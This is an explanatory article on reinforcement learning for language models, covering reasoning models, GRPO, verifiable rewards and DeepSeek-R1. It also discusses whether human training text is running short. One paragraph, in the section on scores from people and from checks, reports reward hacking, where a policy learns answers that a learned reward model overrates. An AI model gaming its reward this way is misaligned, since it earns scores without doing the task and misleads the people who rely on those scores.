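# Reinforcement learning and reasoning models as a source of AI progress when training text runs short

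## How language models are trained, and where trial and error comes in

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, and training sets them. For years developers improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text written by people, which took ever more computing power. Since late 2024 they have put growing effort into another method, reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known products of this work are reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer.

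RL comes late in training and depends on what the model learned in earlier stages. Most commercial developers disclose little about their training stages, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, discloses nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, the method and the test scores for each stage. The institute's largest reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, has 32 billion parameters. It is small compared with the big commercial systems, but its training follows broadly the usual order.

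### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word is usually one token, and a rare one splits into several. In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token, so pretraining can use trillions of tokens but also depends heavily on how much text exists.

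Olmo 3 32B was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and similar material. A shorter second phase used batches of 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and was followed by another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The second phase overlaps somewhat with the later stages of training, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included some instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for those stages.

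Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, which puts the main pretraining run of Olmo 3 32B at about 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion). Ettinger and colleagues calibrated their tests using models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

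This training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts, mathematics and code, but has only been trained to continue documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a page of exercises. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

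### Imitating worked answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers, and the training program again raises the probability of each token in the example. The developers of Olmo 3 Think assembled about 2.25 million examples and trained the model on each one twice. Most of each example is a chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. Other reasoning models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote these chains of thought. Where a check was possible, such as running a program against tests, the developers discarded the examples that failed.

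On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the base model scored about 44% and the fine-tuned model 95.6%. The two tests used different set-ups, so these scores give only a rough estimate of the improvement.

Imitation has limits, though. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that training on human solutions caps a model at the level of its examples, and that such solutions often leave out where the writer checked a step or went back. Olmo's examples came from models whose chains of thought do include such steps, but imitation still stopped helping. When Ettinger and colleagues took a fine-tuned development model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, its average score over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5.

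They then paired each of the same answers with one from a far weaker model and trained the development model to favour the better of the two, and the average rose to 72.9. Olmo 3 Think therefore went through an extra stage of this kind, on 200,000 pairs, between fine-tuning and RL. This stage, which many developers of open reasoning models skip, is still not trial and error, because other models wrote both answers in each pair.

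### One multiplication, learned two ways

Suppose the task is 17 × 24. For supervised fine-tuning, someone must supply a worked solution: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. The training program makes "340" more likely after "17 × 20 =", then "68" more likely after "17 × 4 =". It adjusts the model in this way at every token, always towards this particular solution.

For RL nobody needs to supply the working. The problem and the number 408 are enough. The model writes several solutions of its own, and a small program compares each final answer with 408. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the number that scores it is the reward. Four rollouts might look like this:

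| Rollout | Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 × 25 = 425; 425 − 17 | 408 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 418 | 0 |

The training program makes the tokens of rollouts 1 and 3 somewhat more likely and those of rollouts 2 and 4 somewhat less likely. In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next output a probability, and training shifts the policy towards outputs that earn reward. Training also shifts it towards the shortcut in rollout 3, which was not in the worked solution, because the check covers only the final answer. For the same reason, a rollout with two errors that cancelled out would have scored 1.

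Fine-tuning gives the model a target for every token, whereas RL gives it only one number for a whole rollout, and rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens in the training of Olmo 3 Think. If all four rollouts had failed, or all four had succeeded, there would be no difference in reward to learn from, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. The model must therefore solve a problem at least occasionally before RL can help with it. Guo and colleagues credit the mathematics and code in their base model's pretraining text with enabling it to produce plausible attempts.

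Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. In the table, two of the four rollouts are right, so the estimated pass@1 for this problem is 50%, and the problem counts as solved under pass@4. If each attempt at a problem is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.1, ten attempts give about 65%. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k can produce right answers but seldom does so on a given attempt. Because the result of a single attempt is partly luck, careful testers average over many. Ettinger and colleagues used 32 per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

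For the RL stage, the developers collected 104,869 prompts. Roughly 30,000 were mathematics problems, another 30,000 were instructions with checkable constraints, about 23,000 were coding tasks and the remaining 21,000 were general conversation. The model scored 66.2% on the 2025 AIME after fine-tuning, 70.7% after the stage with paired answers and 72.5% after RL. Another 21 days of RL raised the score to 78.1%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 37.0% before RL to 31.9% after it and 30.9% after the longer run. These results come from one model and one recipe, but the pattern is what one would expect from the method, since a reward for correct mathematics contains no new facts about the world.

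Most of the computing still went into the earlier stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of one graphics processor's time) for the 32B model up to and including its first fine-tuning. The later stages of the reasoning version took about 97,000, or 8% of the total.

### Scores from people and scores from checks

RL was part of chatbot training well before reasoning models appeared, but the scores came from somewhere else. Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described the standard procedure. It starts from GPT-3, a base model, and has three steps:

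1. Hired contractors write good answers to prompts, and the model imitates them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, trains on these rankings until it can predict which answer a contractor would prefer. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The first model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and RL shifts the policy towards high scores.

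The result, InstructGPT, was much more pleasant to use. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also works for requests that have no single right answer, such as a short story or a tactful letter.

A learned reward model predicts human approval from a limited number of comparisons, so a policy trained against it for long enough may find answers that it overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Guo and colleagues observed it in large-scale training, so they did not use learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic. They did use them for general requests and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final RL stage, because more steps risked reward hacking.

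A verifiable reward comes instead from an automatic check that the final answer matches the known one or that the program passes its tests. The Allen Institute's *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Flattery can't change the result, and the check takes little enough compute to run on every rollout, even when there are very many. The check can still have gaps, such as weak software tests, and for many kinds of work nobody knows how to write one.

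Developers mix the two kinds of reward. In Olmo's RL stage, a checker scored mathematics answers as 1 or 0, while another language model scored conversational answers between 0 and 1. About a fifth of the prompts in that stage had a reward that depended partly or wholly on this kind of judgement.

### What reasoning models changed

People had known since 2022 that a model does better on many problems if the prompt tells it to think step by step. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to use its chain of thought productively. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of the older prompting trick. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with a detailed account of its training, so other developers could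 study a working method.

Reasoning models arrived as developers were asking how long pretraining could keep growing with a limited supply of usable human text. RL looks like a way round that limit because the model writes its own training material, while people supply problems and a way to check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, adds that RL has far more potential than training on human text to take a model beyond human performance, because the model is not copying anyone. Guo and colleagues list hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power for RL as the requirements for unlocking a base model's capacity for reasoning, and do not include more text. But DeepSeek's base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before RL began.

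There is also reason to doubt how far RL can be extended. According to *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an Interconnects newsletter article from the early period of reasoning models, the optimistic case depends entirely on RL being able to learn from ever harder tasks. Training at that time mostly rewarded short, self-contained tasks, such as a single mathematics answer or one coding task with tests. Pretraining text covers nearly everything people write about, so it is unclear whether trial and error can supply what is missing if human text stops growing as fast as computing power.

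## How much human text is left for training

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that developers will be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. Developers have disclosed enough since June 2024, when the forecast was made, to check part of it.

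### Where the 300 trillion comes from

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's search index contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central estimates imply a total of about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

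Much of that text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from earlier filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They then adjusted upwards because a model can train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs. Earlier work suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size, but they capped the factor at 5 because the upper end would waste too much computing. The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeats, and the distinct text amounts to roughly 60 to 100 trillion.

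Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The web grows by perhaps 0% to 10% a year, so demand catches up with supply within a few years even if the estimate of the stock is well off. The date also depends on how developers size their models. Many train smaller models on more text than would be most efficient, because these cost less to run afterwards. Using five times the efficient ratio of text to parameters brings the projected date forward to 2027, and using a hundred times brings it forward to 2025.

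The same group has already revised its forecast once. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the stock considerably, because later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can be better training data than curated collections such as books and papers, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm.

The record of dataset sizes since then is incomplete because OpenAI and Google did not report them for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion in its main run in 2025. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, says its base model, MAI-Base-1, was pretrained on 30 trillion. If the 2.4-fold yearly growth had continued from 10 trillion in 2024, the largest runs of 2026 would be using nearly 60 trillion, about twice as many as MAI-Base-1.

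The report also breaks the text down by type, which is more informative than the total:

| Type of text | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
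| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

Microsoft AI left almost half of its general web text unused but went through its mathematics text more than five times. So the shortage in 2026 was of particular kinds of text, above all mathematics, and not yet of text overall. However, the company had only 29.2 trillion distinct tokens left after combining its own web crawl with the public Common Crawl archive, code, books and licensed collections, and filtering the result strictly. That is a third to a half of the distinct text implied by Epoch's central estimate. If other developers filter as strictly, the true stock is probably in the lower part of Epoch's range.

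### What more text buys

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. This is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after the model they went on to build:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average penalty per token when the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

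The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a graph and found that these values fitted it badly, partly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

With the corrected constants, each doubling of the text multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.3658), or 0.776, which is a cut of about 22%. The percentage stays the same, but the absolute gain keeps shrinking:

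| Training text (tokens) | Data term |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.0316 |
| 30 trillion | 0.0245 |
| 60 trillion | 0.0190 |
| 300 trillion | 0.0106 |

Increasing the training text from 30 to 60 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0055, so the model gives the right next token a probability about half a percent higher on average. Even small differences in loss can accompany visible differences in ability.

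These figures are only rough. The original experiments used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so 30 trillion is 60 times the largest. The published constants put the data term at 30 trillion tokens at about 0.069, nearly three times as high. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run grows.

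The formula's practical advice has held up better. Because α and β are nearly equal, the most efficient way to use more compute is to increase model size and training text in the same proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on about a quarter as much text, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

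Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so if the two grow together, each grows with the square root of compute. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. If compute grows fourfold a year, the need for text doubles every year, and a stock ten times current use lasts 3.3 years (log 10 / log 2). If compute grows fivefold, the need grows 2.24-fold a year and the same stock lasts 2.9 years. A developer that used 30 trillion tokens in 2026 would therefore need 300 trillion in about 2029. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, it would last that developer about a year and a half, and if it is 1,000 trillion, four and a half to five years.

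Progress would continue after that date, because a developer could keep enlarging the model while training it on the same text. This shrinks the model-size term, A/N^α, and leaves the data term unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains would level off after matching those from at most about a hundredfold increase in efficiently used compute.

### Training on the same text again

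Repetition is the simplest way to stretch text. The standard early study is Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. When that model went through 44 billion tokens four times, its loss ended only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. They summarised the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

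D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, but each repeat helps less than the one before. According to a fitted formula, four passes over a text have the same effect as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen passes have the same effect as one pass over 10.5 times as much. Repeats can add at most about 15 times the original text, so the total can't exceed about 16 times, however many passes are made.

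Later studies found repeated text less valuable than the formula predicts. When Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, too many passes made the loss rise again because the models were memorising the text. The formula doesn't allow for extra passes doing harm. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text to measure the decline in value directly. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average at four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

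If each repeat is worth half a first pass, five passes are worth 3 times the distinct text (1 + 4 × ½), and ten passes are worth 5.5 times. Epoch's cap of 5 therefore looks reasonable for models trained on far more text than the efficient ratio calls for, but too high for models trained at that ratio. With the text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of passes also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for developers who hope to train ever larger models on a stock of text that hardly grows.

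Better training methods can help models learn more from the same text. Weight decay discourages memorising by constantly pulling a model's parameters towards zero during training. When Kim and colleagues used it at up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the two methods together would match the ordinary recipe with 5.17 times less text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined strong weight decay with a second training signal, which required the model to predict the text with random words in the input hidden. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text.

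Both results come from very small experiments, and the figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to unlimited compute. MAI-Base-1 trained on 150,000 times as many tokens as the 200 million Kim and colleagues used. Microsoft AI found that small-scale results can mislead when it compared a mixture heavy in science text with one heavy in code. Small models did better on held-out science text when trained on the science mixture. The company then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) on about 20 trillion tokens each, and the model trained on the code mixture overtook the other midway through training. The company hypothesizes that two of the science sources contained too many near-duplicates, which helped small models more than large ones. It limited MAI-Base-1 to eight passes over any dataset.

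### Having models rewrite it

A language model can also write new training text, either by composing textbooks or stories from a prompt or by rewriting existing documents. *BeyondWeb* (2025) favours rewriting because it gives wider coverage and takes less computing. In the experiments of *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), for example, a model rewrites each web page several times as an encyclopedia-style article, and the training program mixes these versions with the originals.

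The largest reported gain comes from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). Its method, SynPro, keeps updating the rewriting model during training so that the rewritten text stays useful to the model being trained on it. The paper reports 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition and 3.0 times as many as the best earlier rewriting method. If anything close to this holds for large models, rewriting would make the remaining human text last years longer. Models can already produce enough text for this, since OpenAI's alone reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

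Rewriting a document can present its facts in more ways, which helps a model learn them, but it can't add facts that neither the document nor the rewriting model contains. When models train on the output of earlier models over several generations, the text tends to become more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Villalobos and colleagues found in 2024 that generated text had worked best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games. Reasoning models' chains of thought, which developers can reuse as training text, are of this kind. Microsoft AI used no generated text in pretraining and tried to remove any from its web data.

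### Private text and other media

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, outside the public web, social media platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of text and messaging apps hold about the same amount. Adding both would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Even this assumes that one developer could get all of the text, but competing companies own the platforms. Social media posts are also worse on average than ordinary web text, and training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy.

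Licensed text raises fewer problems, but there is less of it. Books and journals, an obvious target for licensing, made up only 0.6 trillion of MAI-Base-1's 29.2 trillion distinct tokens. Paying people to write more would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

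Code is the best-tested substitute for prose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even for models tested only on ordinary language tasks. Developers have since trained heavily on code, which made up 55% of MAI-Base-1's training tokens, so they have already used much of this gain.

There is less evidence on images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. These estimates cover only how much material exists. The researchers call for experiments to measure how much a language model learns from video about subjects such as law or chemistry.

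### Did a shortage cause the turn to reinforcement learning?

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* attributes the statement "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The remark fits a popular account of recent AI history, in which developers ran out of text, pretraining stalled, and they turned to reinforcement learning because they had no other option.

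The dates don't fit this account well. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, the largest disclosed training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch's central estimate and well below its lower bound. Two years later, Microsoft AI still had unused web text. Pretraining has also kept improving. MAI-Base-1 predicts held-out text better in all four areas tested than the company's previous base model, which had 23 billion active parameters, though both trained on 30 trillion tokens. The improvement came from a larger model and, presumably, better-chosen text.

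Cost would have slowed pretraining even with unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with one trillion parameters is trained most efficiently on 21 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For ten trillion parameters, the estimate is 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using ten times the text efficiently therefore takes a hundred times the compute, and few developers could afford that in one step. The return would also be modest. With the corrected constants for their loss formula, the predicted loss falls from about 1.88 to 1.84. But developers had kept scaling despite diminishing returns since the first scaling laws, so diminishing returns explain a change of course only if a better option had become available.

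RL was a good candidate for scaling because developers had used so little compute on it. Only 8% of Olmo 3 Think's GPU-hours went to the stages after the first fine-tuning, so multiplying the compute for those stages by ten would raise the total by about 70%. Doing the same for the earlier stages would raise it more than ninefold. A developer with a fixed budget would try scaling the later stages even if text were free and unlimited.

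Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A shortage of text could keep a company from exceeding its largest training run, but it does not explain a smaller run, because OpenAI already had the text for the larger one. A better return on compute spent after pretraining does explain it. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI has not published the figures and may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

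Scarcity may still have contributed to the shift to RL in mathematics, where good text is rare. Microsoft AI had only about 300 billion distinct tokens of mathematical text and repeated them more than any other type. Answers are also easiest to check in mathematics, so RL could start in the area where human text was scarcest. For text in general, the shortage is a problem for the end of the decade, so it probably did little to cause the 2024 shift.

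## How a model learns from trial and error, step by step

RL repeats its cycle of attempts, scores and adjustments thousands of times. Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for DeepSeek-R1. One step of GRPO works like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of problems with known answers.
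2. The model writes a group of rollouts for each problem. It picks every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ.
3. A checker gives each rollout its reward, here 1 or 0.
4. The training program compares each reward with the others in the same group. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
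5. The training program adjusts the parameters, so that tokens become more probable where the advantage is positive and less probable where it is negative.

The next step starts from the updated model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a research model, with RL alone for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, or 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million.

### The policy gradient

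In pretraining, the text supplies the right token, so the training program can calculate exactly how each parameter affects the loss. RL has no such formula. The reward comes from a checker outside the model, and a result of 1 or 0 gives no hint of how a small change in the parameters would alter it. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by working with the probabilities of whole rollouts. The quantity to increase is the expected reward:

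J = Σ p(τ) r(τ)

The sum runs over every rollout τ that the model could write. The probability that the model writes τ is p(τ), and the reward for τ is r(τ). Only p depends on the parameters. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise J fastest. Because ∇p equals p ∇log p, the gradient can take this form:

∇J = Σ p(τ) r(τ) ∇log p(τ)

This is an average over the model's own rollouts, so the training program can estimate it from a sample. A rollout's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and supervised fine-tuning raises the same sum for its example answers. With rewards of 1 and 0, the plain method therefore amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers.

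A small sample gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and long rollouts can make the noise worse. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the noise, and this limit grows in proportion to the number of tokens in a rollout. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. This leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts always add up to one, so their changes cancel out. It also lets the model learn from its failures, since a reward of 0 becomes negative.

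### Comparing attempts at the same problem

GRPO takes its baseline from the group. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Two at +1.73 and six at −0.58 add up to zero, so the group as a whole pushes neither up nor down. Other results give other values:

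| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare outcome gets a strong push, upwards if it is a success and downwards if it is a failure. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect, and some developers skip that step. In that version, called Dr. GRPO, the two advantages in the example are +0.75 and −0.25. The choice seems to matter little when answers are scored simply as right or wrong. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's and not dividing at all, and found similar results for all three.

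Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a false start of 500 tokens, those tokens become more probable along with the rest. The method relies on averaging across thousands of problems. Bad steps should turn up more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so on balance their probability should fall.

### Limiting each update

Writing rollouts is slow, so developers often use the same rollouts for more than one update. DeepSeek had its model write 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, with one update for each. By the sixteenth update, the rollouts came from a version of the model that was 15 updates old. GRPO corrects for this with a probability ratio:

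ρ = (token's probability under the current model) / (token's probability under the model that wrote it)

The full objective, which the training program tries to increase, is the average over all tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

minus a penalty described below. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Say ε is 0.2 and the model gave a certain token a probability of 10% when it wrote the rollout. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises until the token's probability reaches 12% and then stops rising, so there is no reason to push it further. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 8%. The limits apply until the model writes fresh rollouts. They keep a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the model too much.

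Taking the smaller of the two values means that clipping doesn't limit the correction when earlier updates have made a bad token more probable or a good token less probable.

Developers choose very different values for ε. DeepSeek set it to 10 in the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, which lets a token become eleven times as probable and sets no limit on how far its probability can fall. With a smaller value, many tokens hit the limit and stopped contributing to learning, while a larger value could make training unstable. An alternative called CISPO caps the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved levelled off considerably higher with CISPO than with a clipped objective.

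The penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* weighted this penalty at 0.04. DeepSeek used a weight of only 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over the whole run. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) dropped the penalty to encourage exploration. The penalty makes sense when training is meant to refine a chatbot's style, but it restricts a model that has to find new ways of solving problems.

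Training methods also differ in how they average. The original formula divides each rollout's total by its length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. A token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the push it would get in one of 1,000. Microsoft AI instead counts every token in the batch equally. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by giving every problem equal weight.

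### Matching problems to the model

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, as with the four attempts at 17 × 24, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Generating those rollouts still takes as much compute as generating any others.

A group of rollouts is useless for training if all of them are right or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this in a group of G rollouts is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a group of eight, that is about 10% at p = 25% and 92% at p = 1%. Larger groups help with hard problems, since only 28% of groups of 128 would be useless at p = 1%, but each of those groups requires sixteen times as many rollouts.

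Olmo 3 Think's developers discarded the useless groups, and the method in *Reasoning Curriculum* does the same. Microsoft AI also removes groups in which almost all rollouts agree, because they too provide little information about which attempts were better. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and those problems stop being useful. A long run therefore needs increasingly hard problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

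### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first open demonstration that RL alone could turn a base model into a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek had already used GRPO in 2024 on a supervised fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, modestly raising its score on the MATH competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. That run capped answers at 1,024 tokens and took its rewards from a learned reward model.

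For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company used a far larger base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning so that human examples would not limit what the model tried. The company used a short template to ask the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format, regardless of how the model reasoned.

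During training, the model's average pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) reports the 77.9% figure, as does the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*. The first version of that text, from January 2025, reported 71.0%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and its most common answer is scored. A longer training run may explain the higher pass@1, because the score jumped late in training, at step 8,200.

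The model's responses also grew longer throughout training, until it was using hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore and revise its solutions. DeepSeek did not reward length directly, but longer reasoning presumably led to correct answers more often, so training made it more common. The company's settings also played a part. The jump at step 8,200 came when it raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and response length jumped at the same time.

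At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the chains of thought. In one example, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots and goes back to check its steps. This behaviour was useful, and no one had written examples of it for the model to imitate. But the base model's pretraining text surely included examples of people checking their work, so RL may have made an existing habit more common.

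DeepSeek-R1-Zero often produced reasoning that was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following detailed instructions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples. The table gives scores along the way, including on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

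| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| R1 after first RL stage | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1, final | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

The extra stages raised the AIME score by only two points and lowered the GPQA Diamond score by four. They mainly made the model pleasant to use and good at following instructions. Nearly all of its mathematical ability had already come from RL on checkable problems.

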